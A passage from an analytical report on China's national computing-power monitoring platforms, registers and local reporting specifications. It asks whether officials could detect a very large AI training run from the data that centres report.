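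The visibility of a training run also depends on how much the local platforms aggregate their figures before sending them on. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 2 per cent of the capacity that the platform monitored in August 2026. It could be lost among normal changes in demand in a regional total. It would be conspicuous in figures for a single centre, because some 29,000 cards would become busy together and stay busy for three months, and officials would at least know which operator to contact.

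The NDA counts the facilities it monitors, which suggests that the national platform has at least one entry for each. Each entry may contain live readings or little more than a name and a capacity. The data also passes through local governments before it reaches Shenzhen. A provincial data bureau answers first to its provincial government, and a province that has built half-empty centres has some reason to overstate their utilisation.

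### How much of the capacity it covers

As described by Global Times, the NDA's report on 2025 gives the number of monitored facilities (1,129) but not their combined capacity. MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by the middle of that year, so the platform covered perhaps a sixth of them by number. Its coverage by capacity was much higher a few months later, which suggests that the NDA started with the big sites, a sensible order for anyone interested in large training runs.

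Later announcements include capacity figures. CGTN reported that 1.37 million PFLOPS were connected, out of 1.88 million installed at the end of March 2026. On 28 August state television, citing the NDA, put monitored capacity at 1.45 million PFLOPS at FP16, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That figure is best compared with the installed total for the end of June, 2.185 million PFLOPS, which MIIT's chief engineer Zhong Zhihong gave in a state television report that September.

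| Monitored capacity | Installed capacity | Share | Official description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 million PFLOPS, announced April 2026 | 1.88 million PFLOPS, end of March | 73% | "about 72%" |
| 1.45 million PFLOPS, announced 28 August 2026 | 2.185 million PFLOPS, end of June | 66% | "over 60%" |
| 1.45 million PFLOPS, announced 28 August 2026 | 2.592 million PFLOPS, end of September | 56% | none |

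The monitored share fell even though monitored capacity grew. The platform added 80,000 PFLOPS between the two announcements, while the country installed 305,000 PFLOPS between March and June alone. On 1 August, between the two announcements, Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) put the share at about 70 per cent, but that figure was probably already out of date.

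The figure for monitored capacity is from August, two months after one installed total and one month before the next. If installed capacity grew evenly between those totals, China had about 2.45 million PFLOPS at the end of August, and the platform was monitoring 59 per cent of it. The official "over 60 per cent", which People's Daily's app repeated in September, therefore seems to be based on the June total, unless the platform added a good deal more capacity in the meantime. MIIT announced the installed totals, while the NDA counted the monitored capacity itself, and the two agencies may have different rules about what to include.

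The falling share may only reflect a delay in connecting new centres. Even a delay matters for large training runs, because new clusters are more likely to have the newest cards and the size such runs need. On these figures, capacity outside the platform rose from about 510,000 PFLOPS to 735,000. The larger figure is enough in theory for 25 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The real number would be much smaller, because much of this capacity is presumably in centres that could never host such a run.

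The platform does not monitor all the capacity even inside the hubs. CGTN reported that the eight hubs held more than 80 per cent of national capacity at the end of March, or at least 1.5 million PFLOPS. The platform was monitoring 1.37 million PFLOPS, and Wang and Wu say that this included some capacity outside the hubs, so at least 130,000 PFLOPS inside them must have been missing, and probably more. One likely reason is that the platform covers the ten clusters, which occupy only parts of the hubs. The cluster for the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub, for instance, is at Zhangjiakou in Hebei province, so a computing centre in Beijing can be in the hub but outside its cluster.

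MIIT says its own platform has connected all 31 provincial-level regions. The NDA has not claimed such complete coverage, and its rough percentage is somewhat easier to believe because it has gone down as well as up.

### The dispatch operators and the technology companies

According to 第一财经, the August announcement also said that more than 20 "computing dispatch entities" had formally joined the platform to improve its dispatch and operating services, but it named none of them.

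China Mobile is a fairly obvious candidate for the 20-odd, since it already runs a dispatch platform and its product manager appears in both People's Daily articles. So is Inner Mongolia's platform, which does the same kind of work for its region. The operator of the National Supercomputing Internet is another possibility, since Li Bin, a senior vice-president of the computer maker Sugon, told People's Daily's app that the Sugon 8000 cluster in Zhengzhou was connected to the national network's dispatch system. No official source has confirmed that any of the three is included.

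The Zhengzhou connection gives the planning agencies at least some link to the largest cluster in the science ministry's network. HK01 reports that the cluster supports more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, so someone there is keeping a list of what it does. It is unclear whether that list is sent to Shenzhen along with the capacity figures.

A dispatch operator finds room for customers' computing jobs on clusters that others own. Twenty operators could together reach thousands of machines or very few, so the number of operators is a poor guide to how many cluster owners have connected.

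It is also a poor guide to the companies most likely to train very large models. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei all sell cloud computing and use a lot of it themselves. An owner might welcome a dispatcher's customers for its spare cards, but it has no commercial reason to offer a cluster that is busy with its own model. The NDA's announcement mentions none of the four companies, and there is no public evidence that they connect clusters they reserve for themselves. MIIT's separate plan for linking computing resources targets only the "public" resources of leading firms, so it seems to exclude these clusters.

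The coverage figures are weak evidence to the contrary. These companies are among the country's biggest users of accelerators, so it would be hard to reach 73 per cent of national capacity without counting any of their machines. But 第一财经 says the capacity has come "within the scope of monitoring", which could happen in several ways. For example, a data-centre owner could report the total capacity of a building in which ByteDance rents a hall, and the hall would count towards the percentage even if ByteDance's own systems sent no readings. A list of the monitored facilities and the data each one sends would resolve most of this uncertainty.

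### Whether a centre has to connect

The platform's main policy basis is a 2023 document from the NDRC and other agencies, the implementation opinions on East Data West Computing and the national integrated computing network (发改数据〔2023〕1779号). Shanghai's invitation to suppliers cites it, as does MIIT's plan for linking computing resources. Such opinions set goals and divide the work among ministries and local governments. They can carry a lot of weight with officials, whose superiors may judge them on the results.

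Policy opinions have less force against a private company. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to create administrative penalties, so the 2023 document, as a policy opinion, cannot by itself create a fine for a computing centre that stays off the platform.

TC609's document on dispatch has even less power to compel anyone. It is titled *全国一体化算力网算力资源管理与调度技术要求* (TC609-6-2025-05), or technical requirements for managing and dispatching computing resources in the national network. Under the Standardization Law, only mandatory national standards bind everyone, and a committee's technical document is not one. Engineers need the document when they connect a centre, but it creates no duty to connect.

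On 11 September 2026, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council executive meeting on the computing network. 經濟通 reported that the meeting called for stronger monitoring and dispatch of computing resources, better use of market mechanisms, and support for companies that integrate resources. The report mentions neither a duty to connect nor a penalty.

Two academics whom state television consulted afterwards for *国常会最新部署算力网建设 企业将迎来哪些机遇？* (2026) also treated the system as unfinished. Zhu Keli, who founded a research institute on the new economy, recommends improving the mechanisms for project entry, energy review, monitoring and assessment. Wu Yin, an economist at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, says the platform could be used to draw a "dynamic map" of computing resources that covers enough facilities, but he does not say how many would be enough.

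Connection therefore appears to be generally voluntary for private centres, with no known penalty for staying out. Shanghai advertises for partners and asks them for promises, which would be odd if the city could simply order every owner to connect. The NDA has more leverage with its annual survey, because the Statistics Law provides for penalties when a company refuses to answer. But the survey collects only yearly totals, so it cannot replace a live connection.

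Many owners will still find it hard to refuse to connect. The state can instruct telecoms companies it owns to do so, and an office that funds or approves a project can ask for a connection in return. Shanghai already requires firms on its list of recommended suppliers to be able to connect to the city's platform. A company that wants only permits from the government can refuse more easily, and some of the largest developers may be in roughly that position for the clusters they use themselves.

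New investment could make this group more important. Guo Mingjun, who heads the computing economy division at the NDRC's State Information Center, expects the network to attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. HK01 reports that most of it is to come from outside the government. If private owners build most of the new capacity and connect only when it suits them, the NDA will have to offer them something in return for connecting.

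The offer to owners is still vague. Zhang Huawei told People's Daily's app that it was not yet settled how the network would dispatch computing power, whether it should have a single dispatcher or how the proceeds would be divided. Owners will want all of this settled before they let an outsider place jobs on their expensive machines. They give up less under monitoring, since they keep control of the machines, but they earn nothing from it and the government learns how busy the machines are.

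## The industry ministry's platform and its registration of computing resources

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) gives owners a clearer reason to connect. Its China Computing Power Platform includes what officials call a "computing supermarket", where suppliers list machines for rent, so an owner who connects may win some business. MIIT also collects monitoring data through the platform. Separately, it keeps a register of computing centres and is building an interconnection network in which every registered resource has its own code. These schemes cover different machines, though official announcements often mention them together.

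### From ten provinces to 31

MIIT's platform grew by connecting to the provinces' own platforms. The first ten joined on 23 August 2025. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) lists them as Jiangsu, Shandong, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Henan, Shanxi, Qinghai, Ningxia, Xinjiang and Liaoning. Only two of the eight East Data West Computing hubs, the Yangtze River Delta and Ningxia, had any territory in this group. The target was to connect 20 regions, including Guangdong, by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028.

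In January 2026 MIIT set a much earlier deadline. According to state television's summary of its notice, the ministry wanted automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 regions and at "key computing firms" by the end of 2026. Regions and firms were to join through the platform in two batches, and the ministry also wanted a way to check the quality of their data.

CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, made the announcement on 13 September at a computing conference in Langfang, near Beijing. According to Xinhua, he said that all 31 provincial platforms were connected and formed a uniform national monitoring system.

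The January target also covered key computing firms, but neither Xinhua's report nor state television's mentions them. For large training runs, the firms matter more than the provinces, because a provincial platform can be online without receiving any data from the province's biggest private cluster. The deadline was still more than three months away, so the work on firms may not have been finished.

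The platform has also grown as a marketplace. It had just over 1,000 registered business users in July 2025 and more than 10,000 by September 2026, when it offered over 2,000 computing products and access to more than 300 AI models. According to Economic Information Daily, a Xinhua newspaper, these figures describe the marketplace, or "supermarket". They are a poor measure of how many machines MIIT monitors, since a supplier can presumably list one cluster as several products.

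### What "monitored" means

He Baohong said that China's computing base "can be ascertained", its state "can be sensed" and its operation "can be monitored". These statements describe what the system is able to do, so MIIT could make them before all the computing resources had been counted. A connected province might pass on readings from every centre in its territory or from a few dozen. The conference reports don't give the number of centres, their share of national capacity or the interval between readings. The NDA's claim to monitor roughly 60 per cent of capacity is more modest, but outsiders can compare it with other figures.

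The only figure available is that the platform has accumulated several billion monitoring records. National AI capacity at the end of June 2026 was equivalent to about 2.2 million cards of 1 PFLOPS each. One reading a minute from every card would generate over 3 billion records a day and match the platform's total within days. One reading every five minutes from each of the 7,000 licensed centres would generate about 740 million records a year. Recording half a dozen measures at that rate, such as power or occupancy, would bring the yearly total into the billions. The figure therefore fits frequent monitoring of whole centres much better than detailed monitoring of cards, unless the card data covers few sites or arrives much less often than once a minute.

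CAICT has published a good deal about how a connected system should work. Its January 2026 report on the architecture of a "computing internet" describes the existing networks as separate "strips" for industries and "blocks" for regions, and says users still struggle to find computing power and send work to it. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告(2026年)* (April 2026) divides AI computing services into three layers, resources, interconnection and applications, and treats identifiers as one of the key technologies.

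These reports help explain the design, but they are weak evidence for the claim made in September. An audit would be better evidence if it compared the platform's entries for a sample of known centres with the machines installed there and published the error rate. No such audit accompanied the announcement.

### How a provider registers a resource

The identifier scheme began separately. In July 2024 a public interconnection platform opened at a conference in Chongqing, along with a local platform for the city. According to China Daily's *China's first public computing power interconnection service platform launched in Chongqing* (2024), the public platform could register connected resources and measure whether they were genuine, available and in use. The first resources came from the three state telecoms companies, CloudWalk, SenseTime and JD Cloud. The organisers expected to gather more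 than 1,000 PFLOPS within a year, or about 1,000 H100-class cards. Those six companies surely had far more than that, so a firm can count as connected after contributing only a small fraction of its machines.

MIIT's interconnection plan of May 2025 set out to make this scheme national. Each identifier is to record a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. The plan doesn't list the number of cards separately, although the specification might include it.

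The structure followed in February 2026, when MIIT invited applications to build the nodes through which resources would connect. It calls the system "1+M+N": one national node, which already existed, plus a number of regional nodes and a number for particular industries. Under the ministry's construction plan, a provider joins in four steps:

1. It registers with a node's service centre, which verifies it.
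2. The node's identifier system assigns a unique code to the resource.
3. The resource goes on file at the national node and enters the regional library of identifiers. MIIT calls this "entering the network and the market".
4. The provider connects the resource to the node through a standard interface, so that the node can find it for customers.

Builders of nodes need registered capital of at least 50 million yuan, and operators generally need a telecoms licence, according to 經濟通. Shanghai's notice on industry nodes allows one node per industry in principle. The local industry and communications authorities recommend the applicants.

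MIIT had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026, including one in Guizhou. *Guizhou named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026) describes all 17 as provincial-level nodes. If so, 14 regions had no approved node of their own when MIIT announced nationwide monitoring that month. The article also says that Guizhou's node "will be" jointly operated, so an approved node may not be working yet.

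The provincial branches of the three big telecoms companies will run the Guizhou node with the Guizhou Power Grid. The grid company already knows how much electricity the province's large centres use. As an easy check on owners who exaggerate or conceal their capacity, the partners could compare the company's bills with the registered hardware, but there is no sign that they plan to.

### The six systems of a node

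A regional node has six systems, and the construction plan assigns most of them to particular builders.

| System | What it does | Who builds it at a regional node |
|---|---|---|
| Service centre | Registers resources, handles sales and accepts requests for computing power | Companies, organised by local authorities |
| Identifier management | Assigns codes and looks them up | Communications administration |
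| Resource aggregation | Connects providers' machines and exchanges resource data with the national node | Companies, organised by local authorities |
| Computing selection | Recommends machines and network routes to users | Companies, organised by local authorities |
| Operation monitoring | Collects business information from four sides of the market | Communications administration |
| Security | Scans for vulnerabilities and protects networks, data and applications | Not specified |

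The communications administrations are MIIT's provincial offices and answer to the ministry. This gives MIIT an advantage over the NDA, whose data passes through provincial bureaus that answer first to their own governments. Industry nodes connect to a regional node and accept local supervision. They have no identifier or monitoring system of their own.

The monitoring system could be the most informative part. It collects information in real time from the resource, platform, dispatch and application sides, through gateways that recognise the identifiers. The node then reports this information to the national node.

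Suppose a developer rents 2,000 cards in Guizhou through a reseller. The centre would appear on the resource side, as the provider of the machines. The platform would record the transaction, and the dispatch side would show where the reseller placed the work. If the developer sold a finished AI service through the node, the service would appear on the application side. An official who could link these records would know who was using the cards and possibly what for, which is the fourth level of knowledge.

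The official could do this only if the records shared something like an order number or a customer's name. The construction plan calls the data "business information" and does not list the fields. The stated purpose is to manage the computing market throughout the process, for which the ministry might need only totals of sales and capacity. The gateways also depend on identifiers, so this system would miss work on machines without them.

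MIIT wants the network to carry serious AI work. The May 2025 plan encourages telecoms and cloud companies to sell computing by the card-hour for training and running large models. It also calls for dispatching tasks across 10,000 cards and for software that can train one model on a mixed cluster of up to 100,000 cards. If developers bought computing for their largest runs this way, the node operators would be well placed to see those runs. So far, the published user and product counts offer no evidence that developers are doing so.

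### Public resources and the duty to register

Neither the May 2025 plan nor the construction plan requires owners to register or sets a penalty for not registering. The ministry describes the scheme as market-led and "encourages" companies to open up information about their resources. It also wants common rules for how a resource leaves the network, which suggests that membership is voluntary.

To trade through a node, a provider needs an identifier, and a reseller must register before it can dispatch work to other companies' machines. Both can still sell directly to customers outside the network without registering. MIIT could change this by making an identifier a condition of the telecoms licence, since its provincial offices already supervise the licence holders. It has not announced such a rule.

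The plan's wording also limits the scheme, because it refers throughout to "public" computing resources. The plan never defines the term, but it seems to mean computing offered to outside customers, much as in "public cloud". The ministry's explanation describes a service that users can query and call on as conveniently as water or electricity. Public evidently does not mean state-owned, since the plan's target for 2026 is to connect the public resources of the country's leading computing firms.

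This leaves out clusters that firms keep for their own use. A cluster leased to one developer for two years is harder to classify, because the owner sells computing power but has none to offer the public until the lease ends. The owner might register the cluster anyway, or wait until it has unused cards to advertise. A large training run could easily take place under such a lease.

It is unclear how much computing counts as "public". 李 (2026), in the newspaper 证券日报, reports that public AI computing services had reached 1.407 billion card-hours by December 2025, in a market worth more than 130 billion yuan, but doesn't give the period for the card-hours. If the figure covers a year, it equals about 160,000 cards running continuously, at 92 yuan per card-hour, which is far too expensive. If it covers a month, it equals about 1.9 million cards, at a more normal price of around 8 yuan per card-hour.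 The monthly reading seems more likely, although the market value may include other services. If so, public computing would be a large part of the national total, but outsiders would need the cards' average speed to calculate its share.

Even if MIIT keeps to its timetable, it expects to have connected most public computing only by 2028.

### The ministry's register of computing centres

MIIT does have a register, which is older than the identifier network. In January 2024 the Shanghai commission passed on a ministry survey of data centres, with separate forms for centres in use, under construction and planned, and for small "edge" sites close to users. Companies emailed the forms and sent stamped copies by post. A year later the commission directed companies to an online "computing power registration system" on the MIIT platform, where they had to enter each centre individually and update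 its details.

Both surveys covered centres with more than 100 standard racks (250 kW). That much power can run only about 170 H100-class cards, so any cluster capable of a very large training run is far above the threshold. The register covers sizeable computing centres in general, and MIIT does not appear to keep a separate one for intelligent computing centres.

The 2025 notice is addressed to data-centre and computing-centre companies and does not restrict the survey to public resources. A developer's own cluster is therefore more likely to appear in the survey than in the identifier network, if the developer considers itself such a company. The notice doesn't mention a penalty for failing to register. A licensed operator would probably comply, if only to stay on good terms with its regulator, but a developer that needs no telecoms licence has less reason to do so.

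Different parts of MIIT run the register and the nodes. The Information and Communications Administration Bureau issued the notice on nodes, while the document numbers of the two surveys carry the code of the ministry's communications development department. The departments may well share their records, but somebody still has to match register entries to identifiers, because each entry is a data centre, while an identifier can belong to a pool of machines or to software running on them.

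The national stocktake of April 2025, a separate exercise, covered general-purpose and AI computing facilities but did not list supercomputing, according to Shanghai's notice. Owners of machines like those at Zhengzhou, which switch between scientific calculation and AI work, might therefore have classed them as supercomputers and left them out in good faith.

### Two incomplete ledgers

The systems of MIIT and the NDA overlap a good deal, but each also covers machines that the other may miss.

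| System | What it is meant to cover | How the data arrives | Known position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT register | Centres above 250 kW | Companies enter it in periodic surveys | Online since the survey for 2024 |
| MIIT platform | All 31 regions and key computing firms | Provincial platforms; route for firms unclear | All regions connected, share of capacity unknown |
| MIIT identifiers | Public computing resources | Regional and industry nodes | 17 regional nodes approved |
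| NDA platform | Centres in the national computing network | Local and hub platforms | Roughly 60 per cent of AI capacity |

In Shanghai, the overlap arises because suppliers apply once for two platforms. The city's 2026 invitation to suppliers covers its monitoring and dispatch platform, on the data bureau's side, and an interconnection platform for the Yangtze River Delta, on the communications administration's side. A supplier that applies may therefore appear in both national systems. The joint invitation suggests that the two authorities cooperate locally.

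Nationally, the agencies seem less coordinated. None of the September conference reports on MIIT's platform mentions the NDA's platform or an exchange of data with it. MIIT's interconnection plan calls for the standardised upgrading of other networks, including the National Supercomputing Internet and the China Computing Net, which Pengcheng Laboratory leads. This probably means adopting interfaces that MIIT's scheme can use. The NDA has its own technical committee writing interface documents, so an owner may have to connect the same machines twice.

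MIIT and the NDA appear to be rivals here, though the evidence is circumstantial. MIIT announced its nationwide monitoring about two weeks after the NDA published a coverage figure, but it did so at the annual computing conference, so the timing may be a coincidence. The two agencies also worked together on the 2025 stocktake, and they may have a sensible division of work that they haven't explained well.

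Because the two platforms overlap, officials cannot add their totals to get a national figure. If the NDA's platform covered 60 per cent of capacity and MIIT's covered 80 per cent, at least 40 per cent would be in both, and together they would cover between 80 and 100 per cent. Officials would have to match the entries one by one to find the exact share. MIIT's identifiers could help if both agencies used them, but there is no public evidence that the NDA does.

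Counting identifiers would not work either, because the May 2025 plan provides codes not only for physical machines but also for virtual machines, containers (packaged software that shares a machine with other software) and interfaces through which customers call a service. A centre could register 5,000 cards, and a cloud company that rents them could register its service on the same cards. Adding the two entries would give 10,000 cards. A reliable total has to count the hardware once, regardless of how many registered services run on it.

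If officials did match the lists, they could also estimate how many centres both had missed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that one list has 1,000 centres, the other has 2,000, and 800 are on both. The first list contains 40 per cent of the centres on the second, so if it contains the same share of all centres, there are 2,500 in total. The two lists together cover 2,200 of them, so 300 are missing. But the method assumes that being on one list does not make a centre more likely to be on the other. A private owner who avoids one platform would probably avoid both, so the real number of missing centres would be higher.

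Incomplete records can also distort growth rates. MIIT reported 2,592 EFLOPS for September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, which implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025. The NDA's report gives 1,590 EFLOPS for December 2025, and MIIT's next figure is 1,882 for March 2026. On these numbers, China added about 540 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025 and about 290 in the following one. Builders may have rushed to finish projects before the end of the year. The NDA may also have counted machines that MIIT had missed, or the provinces may have been finding existing machines as they joined the platform, which would raise the national total just as new installations would.

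The 2025 stocktake, conducted for MIIT, the NDA and the NDRC, avoided some of these problems by using the same questions for every company. It is the closest thing China has to a shared national register, but its data are from 31 March 2025. Three months later, the official total for national AI capacity was 788 EFLOPS, less than a third of the September 2026 total.

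## What a centre reports, and whether a training run shows in it

The April 2025 stocktake recorded a single day, but a large training run lasts for weeks or months. To notice one, an official needs regular reports of the right figures. Neither the NDA nor MIIT appears to have published a full list of what centres send to its national platform, and the published summary of MIIT's notice on automated monitoring lists no data fields. A few local specifications are public, and Xiamen's is detailed enough to test whether a training run would show in the figures.

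### Xiamen's daily report

Xiamen, in Fujian province, is outside the eight hubs, so its rules are only an example of what a Chinese city can ask for. The interface document for the city's dispatch platform lists nine groups of "basic indicators" and, under each, the "business indicators" that a computing centre has to send every day.

| Group | What the centre sends | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource pools | Name and ID of each pool of machines | none |
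| GPU servers | ID, name, pool, ordinary processors, memory | number; GB |
| Storage servers | ID, name, pool, capacity | TB |
| Cards | ID of each card, its server, brand, model and rated computing power | T (10^12 operations a second) |
| Customers | Company name, credit code, industry | none |
| Customers' rented capacity | Total for each customer, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips, with the date | P (PFLOPS) |
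| Sales | Capacity sold and unsold, customers, new customers this month | P; number |
| Current status | Share of GPUs, processors, memory and storage in use | % |
| Customers' resource use | 24 hourly values per customer for GPUs, processors, memory, storage, GPU memory and network bandwidth | % |

The inventory has an entry for every card, so an official could see a new batch arrive or an old one disappear. The credit code identifies a registered organisation in China, which makes it easy to find the same customer in other government records. Xiamen asks for everything at the second level of knowledge, much of the third, and the customer's name from the fourth.

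The other half of the fourth level is missing. No field gives a job's type, identity, start and end times, or the number of cards it occupies. The customer entries don't include card or pool numbers either, so an official can see that a company rents 500 PFLOPS but not which machines it is using. If the centre has only one type of card, the official can estimate how many the company is renting by dividing the rented capacity by each card's rating.

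The ratings are less reliable than they look, because centres don't have to state their numerical precision on the form. Where a card's rating is a range, the centre enters the highest value. The document's sample entries give 280 T for two Huawei cards, the Atlas 300T Pro and the Atlas 300I Duo. Huawei's specifications give that figure at 16 bits for the 300T Pro but at 8 bits for the 300I Duo, which is half as fast at 16 bits. A centre with 1,000 of each that followed the example would report 560 PFLOPS, although its 16-bit capacity would be 420 PFLOPS.

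The Chinese name of the status group means "real-time status", but the centre sends it in the daily report, and the sample program labels its data with the previous day's date. A day's delay hardly matters for a three-month run. The more serious limit is that every message must label its pool of machines "public", so the interface has no obvious place for a cluster that a developer reserves for its own use.

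Centres encrypt and sign their messages, which stops outsiders from reading or altering the figures in transit but doesn't ensure that the figures are accurate. Each centre's own software produces its figures, and the document describes no independent meter or inspection to check them against.

### What the contracts add

The centre also uploads its contracts, giving the customer's name and credit code, the date of signature, the start and end dates, the price, a "computing scenario" and a free-text description, and attaches copies of the files. A lease's dates limit how long the customer can have been training on those machines, unless the lease is renewed.

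The contract price may be the most conspicuous part. A 100-day run on 29,000 cards takes about 70 million card-hours. At 8 yuan per card-hour, that comes to over half a billion yuan, and a city official would probably remember a contract that large.

The scenario field is less helpful. Its 13 codes include smart transport, smart medicine, smart agriculture and "smart ocean", but none is for developing AI models, so a company training a general-purpose model would have to pick one that doesn't fit. The free description or the contract might mention training, but someone would have to read it. The document was evidently written for a subsidising city government that wants to know which industries rent computing power.

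### Four figures called utilisation

An official could mistake at least two figures for the utilisation figure in the formula for training compute. Beijing's official glossary of data-centre terms defines "utilisation" as rack occupancy. Xiamen's status group gives the share of capacity that customers have rented, so a centre that has leased 50 PFLOPS out of 100 reports 50 per cent even if the customers' cards are idle.

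Xiamen uses a different Chinese word for its hourly values, which presumably come from the cards' own counters. On Nvidia cards, the standard counter measures the share of time the card is running any program, so a card can be running all day and still achieve much less than its peak rate.

Suppose a centre has filled 90 per cent of its racks and rented out 60 per cent of its cards. The rented cards are running 95 per cent of the time, at an average of 40 per cent of their peak rate. The centre could report any of these four percentages as utilisation. An official who put the 95 per cent into the formula instead of the 40 per cent would overestimate the customer's computation by a factor of 2.4.

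### What other local specifications ask for

The Sichuan Communications Society's *四川省智算中心计算资源调度实施规范* (2025) is a standard for use inside AI computing centres. China Mobile's provincial branch helped draft it, and it took effect on 31 October 2025. Under the standard, operators should monitor GPUs, NPUs (processors designed for neural networks), network bandwidth, disk traffic and the length of the job queue. They should also keep records of what the scheduler did and how tasks ran.

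An operator that follows this standard will know a good deal about its customers' jobs, which it could learn from its scheduler logs anyway. But the standard is voluntary and does not require operators to send the records to the government. It is meant to help operators use their machines efficiently.

The Guangxi business federation's draft, which is not in force, would go further. Monitoring platforms would collect each task's type, priority and running time, along with scheduling records, and would read GPU load at least once a minute. The data would pass automatically from the data centre to the platform and then to a higher-level monitoring node, although the draft doesn't specify which fields would reach that node.

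If a province adopted something like this and centres complied, its officials would come close to seeing individual runs. They would still need the number of cards per job. The draft doesn't list this separately, but the scheduling records might contain it. Officials would also have to check the data before it was deleted. The draft requires platforms to keep live monitoring data for at least three months and historical data for at least a year. A platform that kept only the minimum could delete the live data from the start of a 100-day run before the run finished.

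Shanghai's 2026 invitation to suppliers is much vaguer and leaves open whether they have to report their customers' names. The four texts differ in legal status and purpose, and none of them shows what the national platforms receive. But they suggest that collecting job data is technically routine. Xiamen's engineers could have added a few more fields to a form that already has dozens. They didn't, most likely because nobody needed those fields to rent out machines.

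### A run of 10^26 FLOP in the figures

A very large training run of 10^26 FLOP, completed in 100 days, would require the cards to average about 11,600 PFLOPS. At 40 per cent utilisation, this takes a peak capacity of about 28,900 PFLOPS, or 2 per cent of the 1.45 million PFLOPS that the NDA platform monitored in August 2026.

If the cards had been idle before, the national usage rate would rise by two percentage points, say from 60 to 62 per cent. Other changes can be just as large. If usage was 60 per cent in April and the 80,000 PFLOPS that the platform had added by August were still unused, that new capacity alone would have lowered the rate by more than three points. An official looking only at the national figure would then have seen usage fall during the run.

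The national rate might not change at all. A developer that already rents 29,000 cards for experiments can stop the experiments and start one big run on the same cards. The number of rented cards stays the same, and the number of busy ones stays about the same.

The figures for a single site reveal much more. Suppose a centre that reports Xiamen's fields has 40,000 cards of 1 PFLOPS each, and small customers rent 10,000 of them. Then a new customer takes 29,000, and the centre's rented share jumps from 25 to 97.5 per cent overnight. The customer's entry shows 29,000 PFLOPS, and over the next hundred days it accumulates 2,400 hourly GPU values that stay high day and night.

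The series would have some drops, because large clusters break down. An official list of computing research targets, posted by Shantou's city government, includes a platform for training models with trillions of parameters. By 2026 the platform should run stably on 10,000 cards for at least 30 days, with at least 95 per cent of that time spent on effective training. That leaves up to 36 hours over 30 days for failures and restarts. The longer interruptions would appear in the hourly values as brief drops in an otherwise flat line.

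A service that answers users keeps its GPUs busier at some times of day than at others. The sample program in the Xiamen document happens to include an example, an invented customer whose GPU use is 95 per cent around ten in the morning and below 50 per cent before dawn and around midnight. An official could easily tell this pattern from a flat line, though a flat line isn't proof of training.

The official could also calculate an upper limit on the computation. A customer with 28,900 PFLOPS for 100 days can perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations at the rated precision. If its actual utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, it performed between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. This is a decent estimate of the scale, but the range includes 10^26, so it can't show whether a run crossed a threshold set at that level.

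### Smaller runs and lower precision

A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs a tenth of the capacity. Training at 8 bits can halve the number of cards needed. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for its 2024 V3 model at 8 bits. The capacities in the table are all at FP16 and based on an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent.

| Run over 100 days | Precision of the training | FP16 capacity occupied | Share of monitored capacity |
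|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 16-bit | 28,900 PFLOPS | 2.0% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8-bit | 14,500 PFLOPS | 1.0% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16-bit | 2,890 PFLOPS | 0.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8-bit | 1,450 PFLOPS | 0.1% |

The 8-bit rows are somewhat optimistic for the developer. Some steps of the calculation usually stay at higher precision, and faster arithmetic doesn't speed up the connections between cards. If the developer achieved only 30 per cent of the 8-bit peak, the larger run would occupy about 19,300 PFLOPS.

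Officials depend more on figures for individual customers when a run is smaller. A run of 10^25 FLOP would not show up in a national figure that officials round to the nearest per cent. Even in the imaginary 40,000-card centre, it would use only 7 per cent of the capacity at 16 bits, and a few ordinary customers could cause a change of that size by arriving or leaving. The run would still be noticeable in the customer's own entry, as about 2,900 PFLOPS in constant use.

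A developer in a hurry might instead use 29,000 cards and finish the smaller run in ten days. Xiamen's form would record this in 240 hourly values. A monthly average for the centre would show only a third of the increase, and a yearly total would hardly show it.

The missing precision field also affects the upper limit. If a customer's 28,900 PFLOPS is an FP16 rating, the limit for 100 days is 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. If the centre has entered 8-bit ratings, as in the sample entry for one Huawei card, the limit for 16-bit training falls to 1.25 × 10^26. The same reported figure is therefore compatible with limits that differ by a factor of four. Officials could look up the correct ratings from the card models in the inventory, at least in a centre that has only one type of card.

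### Telling training from inference

Steady, heavy use of the cards might come from a large training run or from something else, so researchers have looked for signs that better distinguish training from other work. Training repeats a cycle in which the cards process a batch of data, work backwards through the model to calculate how its numbers should change, and then update them. Inference involves only the first of these stages. In a large run, thousands of cards go through the cycle together and exchange results at the end of it, so their power use rises and falls in unison about once a second.

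The data closest to Xiamen's are the readings that Nvidia cards already produce about themselves. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second, including GPU use, memory use, power and temperature. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia card, using up to eight cards at a time. They used these data to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. When nobody tried to disguise the work, it classified 98.2 per cent of cases correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the other work as training.

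These are good results, but they may not carry over to Chinese hardware. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when Rahman and Tajdari trained the program on one type of data-centre card and tested it on another, but often fell below 50 per cent when they trained it on consumer cards and tested it on data-centre cards. They tested no Huawei cards or other Chinese accelerators, which report their own readings and now fill a growing share of China's computing centres. An agency would probably have to record its own examples and retrain the program.

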